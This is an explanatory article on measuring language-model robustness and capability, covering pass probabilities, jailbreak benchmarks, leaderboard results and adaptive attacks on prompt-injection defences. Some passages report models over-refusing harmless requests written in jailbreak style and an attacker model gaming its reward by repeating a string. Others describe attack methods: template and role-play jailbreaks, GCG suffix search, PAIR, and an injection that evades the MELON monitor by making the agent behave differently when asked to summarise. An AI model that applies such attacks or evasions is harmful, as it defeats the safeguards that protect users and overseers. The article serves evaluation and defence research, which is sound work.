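# Measuring the limits of language model robustness and capability

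## What a limit of robustness or capability is

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Chat assistants, coding tools and autonomous agents all run on such models. The people who build, buy and regulate them want to know how hard a task must be before a model fails at it (its capability) and how much accidental or hostile pressure a model withstands before it gives wrong or forbidden answers (its robustness). In both cases, the limit is the point on a scale of difficulty or pressure where the model goes from succeeding to failing. That point is hard to locate, partly because a model seldom goes from always succeeding to always failing in one step.

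### Sampled answers and pass probability

The network returns only a score for each text fragment (or token) in its vocabulary. A separate procedure turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token from them, as Harding and Sharadin (2024) explain in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it sometimes picks less likely ones. The same prompt, sent twice, can therefore get a refusal the first time and a full answer the second.

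*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a model's verdict on the same harmful request changes between runs. Larsen put 876 requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the requests got more than one verdict over the twenty runs. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. Some of that variation comes from mixing temperatures, but with the temperature held at 1.0 and only the seed changing, the verdict still changed on 13 to 24 percent of requests. Even at temperature zero, it changed on 5 to 12 percent, which Larsen attributes to floating-point arithmetic on graphics processors and to errors by the model that graded the answers. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the percentages may well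 differ for larger models.

The pass probability of a prompt is the chance that a given model handles it correctly or safely when its answer is sampled at random. A tester estimates it by sending the prompt many times and calculating the fraction of passes. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) used 40 trials for each pair of model and prompt in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*. If the true pass probability is one half, an estimate from 40 trials has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about 8 percentage points. A single trial gives little evidence for distinguishing a prompt that the model passes 60 percent of the time from one that it passes 95 percent of the time.

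A test score combines many pass probabilities into one number. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) defines accuracy as the chance of solving a question in one attempt, averaged over all questions. This average can stay the same while the individual probabilities change considerably. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from two Llama 2 chat models to 100 harmful prompts under 49 sampling settings. The share of single answers that complied stayed near 20 percent, except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance of success to a small one. That shift helps an attacker who can try repeatedly, and the average doesn't show it.

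### Two senses of robustness

Robustness covers both resilience to natural, unintended variation in the input and resilience to malicious changes. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) separates the two by intent, and Maloyan (2026) gives a formula for each in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*.

For resistance to attack, Maloyan starts from a stated set of admissible attacks, each of which is a rule that turns a prompt into an altered prompt. The risk of an attack is the probability that it draws a bad output, multiplied by the severity of the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Then:

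adversarial robustness = 1 − (the largest risk of any attack in the set)

A single attack that always works and does the greatest possible harm brings the robustness figure to 0, however many other attacks fail. The figure also depends on which attacks are admissible, since adding one can lower it or leave it unchanged but never raise it. A claim that a model is robust therefore means little unless the claimant specifies which attacks it is robust against. Testing only some of the admissible attacks may miss the worst one, so, sampling error aside, the result can overstate robustness but not understate it.

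To measure stability under harmless changes, Maloyan considers all variants of a prompt within a small distance of it. Distance may be the number of tokens replaced, the number of single-token edits, or a numerical estimate of the difference in meaning. He then compares the model's next-token probabilities on the original and on each variant, step by step along one reference answer, using a measure of divergence that runs from 0 (identical) to 1. The stability score is 1 minus the divergence for the worst variant, averaged over prompts. For a model that outputs only a verdict, a simpler score is the share of prompts on which no small change flips the verdict. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) lists typical harmless changes, including rewording, a different order of answers and a different output format. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question doesn't change which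 one is right, and a stable model still picks the right one.

Both formulas measure a worst case rather than an average, but they differ in which changes they allow and in what they count as failure. A model that complies with every harmful request is perfectly stable, because its decision never changes, but it has no resistance to attack. For attacks that stay within the small neighbourhood of the original prompt, Maloyan proves that the rate of bad outputs cannot exceed the share of prompts on which some small change flips the decision. This bound assumes that the unaltered prompt gets an acceptable answer, so it does not apply to the model that always complies. For attacks outside the neighbourhood, which include many jailbreaks and prompt injections, Maloyan offers only an approximate relation that has to be fitted to data.

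### Capability under stated elicitation

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put the verb in quotation marks because they do not assume that models have intentions, and they spend most of the paper replacing it with something testable. They say a test needs a set of queries and a condition for success, and the queries have to resemble the tasks that the ability covers. For example, success at spotting forged Yuan vases is evidence of an ability to spot forged Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike.

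Here, the model is only the network that computes the scores. The sampling procedure, the hidden instructions before the user's message, the content filters and the tools are background conditions of the test. A model that gets a long multiplication wrong in a one-line answer may get it right when the prompt asks for intermediate steps, or when the harness (the software around the model) supplies a calculator. The network is the same in each test, but the elicitation differs. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training or repeated sampling that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. Capability is therefore success on a class of tasks under stated elicitation, and a reported failure is evidence about both the network and the elicitation.

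Definitions of capability differ on how often the model must succeed. Harding and Sharadin require reliable success. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* treats a question as within a model's capability once the chance of solving it exceeds a small threshold, typically between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. A task that a model solves once in fifty attempts is therefore within its capability by the second definition but not by the first. The choice should probably depend on who will use the model's answers. A firm that processes invoices needs reliability, whereas someone testing whether a model can explain a dangerous procedure has to consider a user who will try fifty times and keep the one good answer.

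*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports both a ceiling, the share of tasks that a model solves on at least one of four attempts, and a floor, the share that it solves on all four. In its constructed example, a model first solves nine of ten tasks on every attempt, so its floor and ceiling are both 90%. If it later solves six tasks on every attempt and the other four on none, it has lost the ability to solve some tasks, and both measures fall to 60%. If it still solves nine tasks at least once but none on all four attempts, the ceiling stays at 90% while the floor drops to 0%.

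### The terms of an attack test

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that must not help anyone build a phishing website, a fake login page for stealing passwords. A user might get the bot to help anyway by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. An input that gets a model to do what its developers trained or configured it to refuse is called a jailbreak. Jailbreaks are plentiful, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that one public competition collected over 60,000 successful attacks on production models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

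In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. A third party plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for the user. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the screening model to rank the applicant first. The taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, as summarized by the OECD, uses the term more broadly. It classes attacks like the CV example as indirect prompt injection, and also includes direct prompt injection, in which the user types the overriding instruction. Direct prompt injection amounts to a jailbreak when the aim is forbidden output.

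An attack family is a group of attacks that search for a successful prompt in the same way. The novel-scene trick belongs to the template family, in which an attacker inserts any request into ready-made text. Another family uses a second language model to rewrite a request repeatedly until the target model complies. The budget is the resources the attacker or tester may use, such as twenty attempts per request or three working days of an expert's time.

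The threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what access they have. For the phishing bot, the attacker might be an anonymous customer who knows nothing about the system beyond its replies and wants a working fake login page. A thief who has copied the network's parameters requires a different threat model, because the thief may easily carry out attacks that the customer can't.

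A measurement also needs a judge, which is the person, program or model that decides whether an answer counts as a success. The judge's standard can change the result substantially. For example, of the twenty answers to Larsen's request for a copyrighted passage, ten were refusals and seven were partial. The model's pass rate on that prompt is 50 percent if the judge counts partial answers as failures and 85 percent if the judge counts them as passes.

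The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which an attack obtains the forbidden behaviour within its budget. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because the rate counts the requests on which the attack succeeded, not the attempts that succeeded. If a tester has 50 harmful requests, allows ten attempts at each and succeeds on 20 requests, the ASR is 40 percent, even though most of the several hundred attempts failed. With a single attempt per request, the expected ASR is 1 minus the average pass probability of the attacked prompts.

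### Ten prompts, two models

An invented example puts these quantities side by side. Take one forbidden request in ten versions, each in a more elaborate disguise than the one before, and number their difficulty from 1 to 10. A pass is a refusal. Two models, A and B, have these pass probabilities:

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
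| Model B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

A's figures add up to 7.50 and B's to 6.70, so the average score is 0.75 for A and 0.67 for B. On this measure A is the safer model, because somebody who picked a version at random would get past A a quarter of the time and past B a third of the time.

Attackers do not pick at random. The best choice against either model is version 10, which works 95 times in 100 on A and 56 times in 100 on B. If every success counts as fully severe, Maloyan's adversarial robustness over these ten attacks is 0.05 for A and 0.44 for B, and the order has reversed. (B's lead depends on the attacker having one try, since five tries at version 10 would get past B about 98 percent of the time.)

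We estimate the difficulty at which each model passes half the time by drawing a straight line between neighbouring versions. A passes version 8 with probability 0.60 and version 9 with probability 0.30, so it crosses one half at 8 + 0.10/0.30, or about 8.3. B passes version 9 with probability 0.54 and version 10 with probability 0.44, so it crosses at 9 + 0.04/0.10, or 9.4. B therefore tolerates heavier disguises than A, although it fails more often on light ones.

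The worst case and the halfway point can also rank the models differently. Suppose version 3 is in a language for which B got little safety training, so B passes it with probability 0.02 instead of 0.76. B's average falls to about 0.60 and its worst-case score to 0.02, but its pass probability still crosses one half at 9.4 on the way to the hardest versions. A now leads on the average and the worst case, while B leads on the halfway point. In the Rasch model, the chance of passing depends only on ability minus difficulty. If both models followed it, none of these reversals could occur, because the more able model would have the higher pass probability on every version.

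The arithmetic would be the same for ten programming tasks. But with a coding model, more people care about how hard a task it can finish half the time than about which task it does worst.

Four approaches to testing start from different parts of such a table. Testers using fixed attacks give every model the same prompts and compare the averages. Testers using adaptive attacks search for the prompts that work best against a particular system. In boundary search, the method of Wang and colleagues, testers look for prompts that a model passes about half the time and use them to place the model on a scale of difficulty. In capability mapping, testers sort prompts by the skills they require and chart where a model succeeds and fails.

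## The case for a fixed set of attacks

A tester who wants to compare two models needs prompts of equal difficulty, and the simplest way to get them is to send both models the same prompts. The ten disguised requests in the table above show how the choice of prompts alone can reverse the order of two models. If one laboratory tests model A on versions 1 to 5 and another tests model B on versions 6 to 10, A passes 97 percent of the time and B 58 percent. If the laboratories swap versions, A passes 53 percent of the time and B 76 percent.

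Much of what developers publish about jailbreaks can't be used to compare models from different companies. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, for example, reports that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. That is little help to a buyer choosing between Astra and a competitor's model. As FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, notes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), comparing a model with its predecessor can show that it has improved, but not whether it is secure or how it ranks against other companies' models.

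Fixed attacks also let a tester separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the request. The industry consortium MLCommons built its jailbreak benchmark on this idea. Its testers send a harmful request in plain form, send the same request again inside an attack, and apply the same judge to both answers. They then calculate:

resilience gap = (share of safe answers to plain requests) − (share of safe answers under attack)

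The model, the request and the judge are the same on both sides of the comparison, so apart from sampling noise and judging errors, the difference in results comes from the attack. Anyone who has the prompts can repeat the measurement after a model update or check somebody else's result.

Governments and large buyers also have reason to want fixed attacks, because they can't enforce a rule that models must withstand attack unless developers and inspectors agree on which attacks count. Without that agreement, a company might fail because its inspector was more skilful than its competitor's. FAR.AI suggests that governments could write a shared minimum standard into procurement contracts and use it to decide which models need closer scrutiny.

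### Templates, rewriting and gradient search

Attack sets commonly draw on three families: templates, rewriting by another model, and gradient search.

The novel scene in the phishing example is one template. Others set up a role-play, claim official authority, or ask for the answer as entries in a structured form. Somebody has already found the wording by trial and error, so using a template takes only one query per request, and the same template fits thousands of requests.

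PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the trial and error. The tester gives a second language model, the attacker, a forbidden request and instructs it to make the target comply. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge model scores how fully the answer complies. The attacker then uses its prompt, the answer and the score to write a revised prompt. The loop runs until the judge records a success or the budget runs out. PAIR only needs to send the target prompts and read its replies, and the prompts are ordinary prose. But each round requires calls to all three models, and the finished prompt usually works for only one request.

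GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), from work by Zou and colleagues in 2023, leaves the request as it is and adds a string of tokens after it. The program looks for a suffix that makes the target likely to begin its reply with an agreeing phrase, since a model that has begun by agreeing tends to continue. In symbols, it minimises

loss(suffix) = −log P(agreeing phrase | request + suffix)

Tokens are discrete, so the program can't adjust them by small amounts. Instead, it uses the gradient of the loss to estimate how much each possible replacement at each position would help. It samples a batch of single-token swaps from the most promising ones, runs the model to get the true loss for each, keeps the best and repeats. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so GCG works directly only on models whose weights the tester has. Zou and colleagues found that a suffix optimised on such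 models can also work on others, which is how testers apply GCG to closed systems. The suffix usually looks like gibberish.

PAIR and GCG are search procedures, so to include them in a fixed set of prompts, a tester runs the search on one model, stores the resulting prompts and sends them to all the others. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) intended to exclude from the ranking every model that helped create the attacks, because prompts tuned to a model put it at a disadvantage. They later found that one ranked model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had helped generate one of the attacks. This affected about an eleventh of that model's results under attack. A tester could instead run the search afresh on each model, which keeps the procedure fixed but makes the attack adaptive, because each model then faces prompts tuned to it.

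### From HarmBench to the MLCommons benchmark

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, established this kind of testing for language models. As Maple and colleagues describe them, HarmBench is a standard framework for comparing automated attacks, with specially trained classifiers as judges. JailbreakBench fixes a list of forbidden behaviours and a threat model, uses a language model as judge, and requires contributors to publish their attack prompts. Both are now mainly of historical interest. Their judges and lists of harms differ, so a success rate from one doesn't carry over to the other, and developers have had access to their public materials for about two years.

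Later projects keep more of their test prompts private. The data company Scale AI used to rank models on 1,000 human-written prompts in *Adversarial Robustness*, a ranking it now labels as deprecated since January 2025. For its *Fortress* benchmark, experts wrote just over 1,010 adversarial prompts. The company published 500 of them and also keeps a private set to prevent contamination. Each adversarial prompt has a harmless counterpart, which exposes models that score well by refusing nearly everything.

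In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) published a methodology for choosing attacks. It said that testers often relied on informal collections, so each organisation tested against a different set and none could justify its coverage to an auditor. The methodology classifies single-message attacks by how they work on the model, using four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. Each attack belongs to exactly one mechanism, so a tester can state which mechanisms a set covers and which it omits. MLCommons said that this was not yet a benchmark.

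The benchmark followed in October. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight models with downloadable weights, both in plain form and with attacks applied. They implemented twelve attacks but excluded one from the results because their judge could not handle it. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08 percent on plain requests to 18.65 percent under attack, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap was about 21 points for the three smallest models. The requests that models refused most reliably in plain form lost the most protection. For violent crimes, unsafe answers rose from 1.56 to 16.67 percent. Among the attack categories, role-play and templates were the most effective, with 35.7 percent unsafe answers, while encodings, direct override commands and small perturbations of the text produced between 12.0 and 14.9 percent.

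These percentages are rough because the judge's error rate in the main run is unknown. On a calibration set, the judge flagged 37.9 percent of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4 percent of unsafe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9 percent of all answers in the main run, but it flagged only half that many, so the calibration answers must have been harder to judge than the typical answer in the run. Maple and colleagues therefore publish only grades and overall gaps for individual models, and advise against reading the unsafe-answer rates as precise.

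### The AI Security Leaderboard

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe FAR.AI's test of closed commercial models and the Minimal Standard for Safeguards that goes with it. The test covers only help with weapons and cyberattacks. A developer meets the standard if no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets operational help from its model in these areas. The list includes only static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out GCG and other searches that adapt to the target, because running one for every combination and every request would cost too much.

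They collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote their own version of most of them, since companies tend to block the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks. Twenty-three of the techniques are core strategies, which carry the harmful request. Another 21 support the request, for example by inventing a persona or earlier turns in which the model complied. Seventeen are transformations, such as encoding the text or turning it into an image, and 6 are scripted follow-up messages. An attack combines one core strategy with any number of supporting techniques, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up, which allows more than 100 million combinations.

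The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over the core strategies. An experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500, choosing supporting techniques that tend to work. Each of the 1,500 attacks then went through three rounds, separately for each model and each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

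1. The attack had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in the domain.
2. It then had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests.
3. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the domain's full set of 72 requests, which is 54 of them.

Half of the requests, which outside experts reviewed, are for specific technical content with little legitimate use. The other half openly state a harmful purpose. The choice of requests matters because in earlier tests for *ClearHarm*, FAR.AI found that many jailbreaks that look very effective on existing datasets are much less help in extracting clearly harmful information. Without a jailbreak, the models refused almost every request. In ten tries per request, Grok 4.5 complied at least once on 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none.

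The tests ran in late June and mid-July 2026. The totals come from the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), and the other figures from Timm and colleagues:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
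| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

Of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5, 77 percent were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3 percent of the random ones. For Gemini, the shares were 46 and 1.8 percent. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more successfully. Across the ten model-domain pairs for Grok and Gemini, random and expert-guided success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, so random search alone was enough to show where each model was weak.

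The counts are probably too low. An attempt was scored as a success only if three automated graders agreed that the answer complied, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful content. When checked against human labels on 600 answers, the graders together wrongly reported a success for 2.3 percent of failed attempts but missed 23.6 percent of real successes. At those rates, a jailbreak that worked on 75 percent of requests would score about 58 percent and not be counted.

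The judge may also partly explain why the team found no universal jailbreaks in biology on any of the four models. (This doesn't match the launch statement's claim that a $58 attack got harmful information from Grok in every domain.) The judge missed a third of real successes in biology, so if a jailbreak worked on all 72 requests, it might count only about 48 successes, which is below the bar. But the same judge recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3, so its misses can't be the whole explanation. Filters are another likely reason, since every provider's system blocked at least 80 percent of plain biology requests before the model answered.

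### What a jailbreak costs to find

Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what they spent on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. This works out to a total of about $3,650 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. The figures cover use of the models but not the work of building the toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would pay.

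An attacker needs one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for somebody who tries random candidates in turn, screens each on 8 requests, and tests those that pass on about a hundred. The estimate has this form:

expected cost = (price per attempt) × (attempts per candidate) × (candidates tried) × (redundancy factor)

The full test takes 103 attempts, the fewest that give an 80 percent chance of confirming a jailbreak with a true success rate of 85 percent while accepting one at 75 percent no more than 5 percent of the time. Using the first 8 attempts as a screen avoids most of these attempts. If one candidate in ten passes the screen, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate. The number of candidates tried depends on how common working jailbreaks are in the pool. The redundancy factor is 1 when the successful jailbreaks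 share no techniques other than those common to all candidates. It rises as they become variants of one idea, because an attacker then has fewer independent methods of attack.

By this method, a first universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 on Grok, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini, leaving out biology. Without the screening step, the ranges are $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The launch statement gives a price of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, much lower than the $206 this method estimates for a first jailbreak. Timm and colleagues varied the settings and always got the same order of models, so the ranking is much more reliable than the dollar amounts.

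When no universal jailbreak is found for a model, the observed success rate is zero and can't be used as a divisor. Timm and colleagues instead use a statistical upper limit on how common jailbreaks could be in the pool. If a share p of candidates works, the chance that n random candidates all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, for example, we can be 95 percent confident that at most about one candidate in 330 works, so an attacker should expect to try at least 330 or so. Timm and colleagues put the resulting minimum cost at $14,200, but they do not give the price per attempt behind it. They report the same figure for Claude Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol and for biology on Grok and Gemini, although these models have different prices, so it can't be used to compare how hard they are to break. The figure also applies only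 to this pool of attacks.

FAR.AI has promised to add new models as they appear, and other testers have already reported on successors to the ones it tested. F5 Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, scores models every month on an index where higher is safer. In August, Grok 4.5 scored lowest at 45.20 and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.01, which fits FAR.AI's ranking. In a later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 is third with 93.31. On 1 December, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. For prompt injection, it measures how often an attack succeeds within 15 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 percent for an open Nvidia model. Google's newer model did best on this test, but prompt injection is a different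 threat from the jailbreaks that FAR.AI tried on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Training to the test and stale attacks

Critics of fixed sets object that developers can train on them. Once prompts are public, a developer can teach a model to refuse those prompts without making it safer against others, and can tune its answers to a public judge. The vendor F5 suspects that models and the filters around them may already be overfitting to public test data. Maple and colleagues describe a subtler form of overfitting, in which a model learns to recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuses any request written in it, even a harmless one. Such a model can give safer answers under attack than to plain requests. Three of the large models in the MLCommons benchmark did so, although Maple and colleagues can't tell whether those models had learned to recognise the style or had failed to understand the altered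 prompts.

Secrecy helps against this but makes results harder to check. MLCommons withholds its attack prompts and lets only authorised auditors and researchers examine them, so an outsider can't rerun the test. The secrecy is also incomplete, since the plain requests used to build the attacks come from a public practice set.

Attacks also become less effective over time. Maple and colleagues sometimes could not reproduce the success rates that an attack's inventors had reported. They attribute this partly to newer models being less susceptible and partly to different definitions of success. A model's score can also change quickly while its name stays the same. F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 in July and 70.28 in August. New safeguards at xAI, different attacks or different scoring could each produce such a jump. In any of these cases, a buyer still relying on the July score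 in August would have been badly misinformed.

But the FAR.AI results suggest that the ideas behind attacks keep working longer than any particular wording. The team took mostly public techniques, rewrote them, and broke two current flagship models hundreds of times.

Supporters of fixed sets also reply that the tests check only for a minimum level of security. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* Timm and colleagues claim only that a model that fails lacks state-of-the-art security, and that one that passes may still be insecure. Training on the test weakens the evidence from a pass, because the model may have learned only the test, but a failure is still just as informative. If a universal jailbreak cost a few hundred dollars to find, the model can be broken for about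 that price, and a developer who knew the attacks in advance has less of an excuse for failing. This is a good argument for using fixed sets to reject models, but a much weaker one for using them to certify models as safe.

Sampling attacks from a large space deals with memorisation more directly. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks are less than 0.002 percent of the possible combinations, so the next edition can repeat the test with entirely new ones. It would probably rank Grok and Gemini the same way, because the 95 percent confidence intervals for the share of random attacks that are universal don't overlap (about 5 to 8 percent for Grok and 1 to 3 percent for Gemini). A developer could still train against all 67 techniques. That would block whole mechanisms rather than particular texts, as the Minimal Standard requires, but it might not help against a technique outside the collection or an attacker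 who studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt.

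## The case for adaptive attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other institutions argue that testers should concentrate on the attacker who studies each refusal and adjusts. They think a defence should be judged by how well it withstands someone who knows how it works, designs an attack around it and puts substantial resources into making that attack succeed.

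The title refers to the order of events, in which a developer releases a defence and attackers then choose their methods. A fixed attack is usually older than the defence, so the defence's designers may have known about the attack when they built it. A real attacker sees the defence first and looks for something close to the worst admissible attack, which determines Maloyan's robustness figure. An adaptive test imitates that search. It may also miss the worst attack, but it usually comes closer than a fixed attack does.

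### The lesson from image classifiers

The argument comes from earlier research on image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into categories. An adversarial example is a picture with changes so small that a person doesn't notice them, but which the network puts in the wrong category. Pixel values are continuous numbers, unlike tokens. An attacker who has the network can therefore calculate how each pixel affects the error and change the picture in many small steps:

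next picture = Proj(current picture + step size × gradient direction)

Proj moves the picture back to within the permitted distance of the original.

Many defences stopped this procedure without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless. Some cleaned up the picture with an operation that has no usable gradient. Others altered the picture at random, or chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded.

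Each trick had a countermeasure. If a cleaning step leaves pictures nearly unchanged, the attacker can apply it when computing the network's output and ignore it when computing the gradient. If a defence alters pictures at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random alterations. Using such methods, Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy under attack to 9 percent or less for six of the seven defences, and to 55 percent for the other. But they did not refute the claims made by the designers of adversarial training, which trains a network on new adversarial examples generated throughout training. A network trained this way still classified 47 percent of pictures correctly under attack.

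According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a proven attack may fail against a new defence only because it needs adjusting, since researchers have adapted all existing attacks, including their default settings, to existing defences. The paper calls tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

Most designers soon adopted adaptive tests, but often did them badly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences with such tests rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks. Some designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. In other cases, the attack maximised a quantity that did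 not reliably indicate success, so even a perfect search could have failed. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) showed that a program could do at least part of the work. The program assembled attacks from reusable parts and tuned them to each of 24 defences. It found between 3.0 and 50.8 percent more adversarial examples than the best standard tool on 10 of the defences, and did about as well or better on the rest.

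### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues think that people who build defences for language models are repeating these mistakes. They typically test against a fixed list of attack texts, or against weak search methods not designed with the defence in mind. A stronger attacker repeats four steps: propose candidate prompts, score how close each came to succeeding, select the best, and update how new ones are proposed. PAIR is a simple version of this loop. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four forms.

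The gradient form is GCG, which they used against only one defence. They consider gradient methods brittle on text, since tokens are discrete.

In the reinforcement learning form, a language model without safety training writes the attacks. It sends a candidate attack to the defended system, receives the reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. After 32 sessions on the same task, the training program adjusts the attacker model's weights to favour whatever scored well. The attacker model also receives the methodology section of the paper that introduced the defence, so it does part of the tailoring that a researcher had to do by hand in 2020. The scoring needs care, because against one defence the model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing about how well the defence worked.

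The search form keeps a database of past attempts, without changing the attacker model's weights. A controller program sorts the attempts by length and diversity and keeps the best of each kind, so that the search doesn't narrow to one idea too early. It shows a selection to a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro), which writes eight new candidates. A second model grades the results from 1 to 10, because a yes-or-no result would give the search nothing to improve on until it had succeeded. Each search could send the target up to 800 queries, though most levelled off after 100 to 200.

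To test adaptive attacks by humans, Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors typed an injection into a text box, watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, and tried again. Each success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, so shorter attacks scored higher.

### Twelve defences

Of the twelve defences, three change the prompt, three retrain the model, four add a separate filter, and two rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Their designers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but Nasr and colleagues got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against prompt injection, rose from a reported 2 percent to 96 percent. Against Circuit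 Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks, the reinforcement learning attacker succeeded on every request.

Much of the testing used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles email, calendars and chat while somebody else's instructions sit in the material it reads. AgentDojo comes with a static attack, so its results allow a direct comparison on 80 scenarios. The search columns give the success rate, followed by the median number of queries before the first success:

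| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% (13) | 0% | 75% (58) |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% (14) | 0% | 47% (73.5) |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% (14) | 0% | 69% (38) |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% (46) | 0% | 49% (82) |
| MELON | 0% | 89% (20) | 0% | 71% (110) |

Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Against these two defences, the static attack succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while the search succeeded at least 95 percent of the time on three of the four models tested. The 1 percent result came from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, where the static attack already succeeded only 5 percent of the time. On Gemini, Spotlighting did almost nothing to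 stop even the static attack.

PIGuard and MELON are better evidence for adaptive testing, because on Gemini both looked perfect under the static attack. PIGuard, which scans for injected instructions, was the most resistant of the four filters, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74 to 39 percent.

An attacker who knows how a defence works can succeed more often, as tests of MELON found. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the untrusted text, and MELON flags it. When Nasr and colleagues ran their search without telling the attacker model how MELON works, it succeeded 76 percent of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, by finding injections that happened to work only in the first run. When they gave the attacker model a description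 of MELON, it soon wrote injections that told the agent to behave differently if its task was to summarise, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

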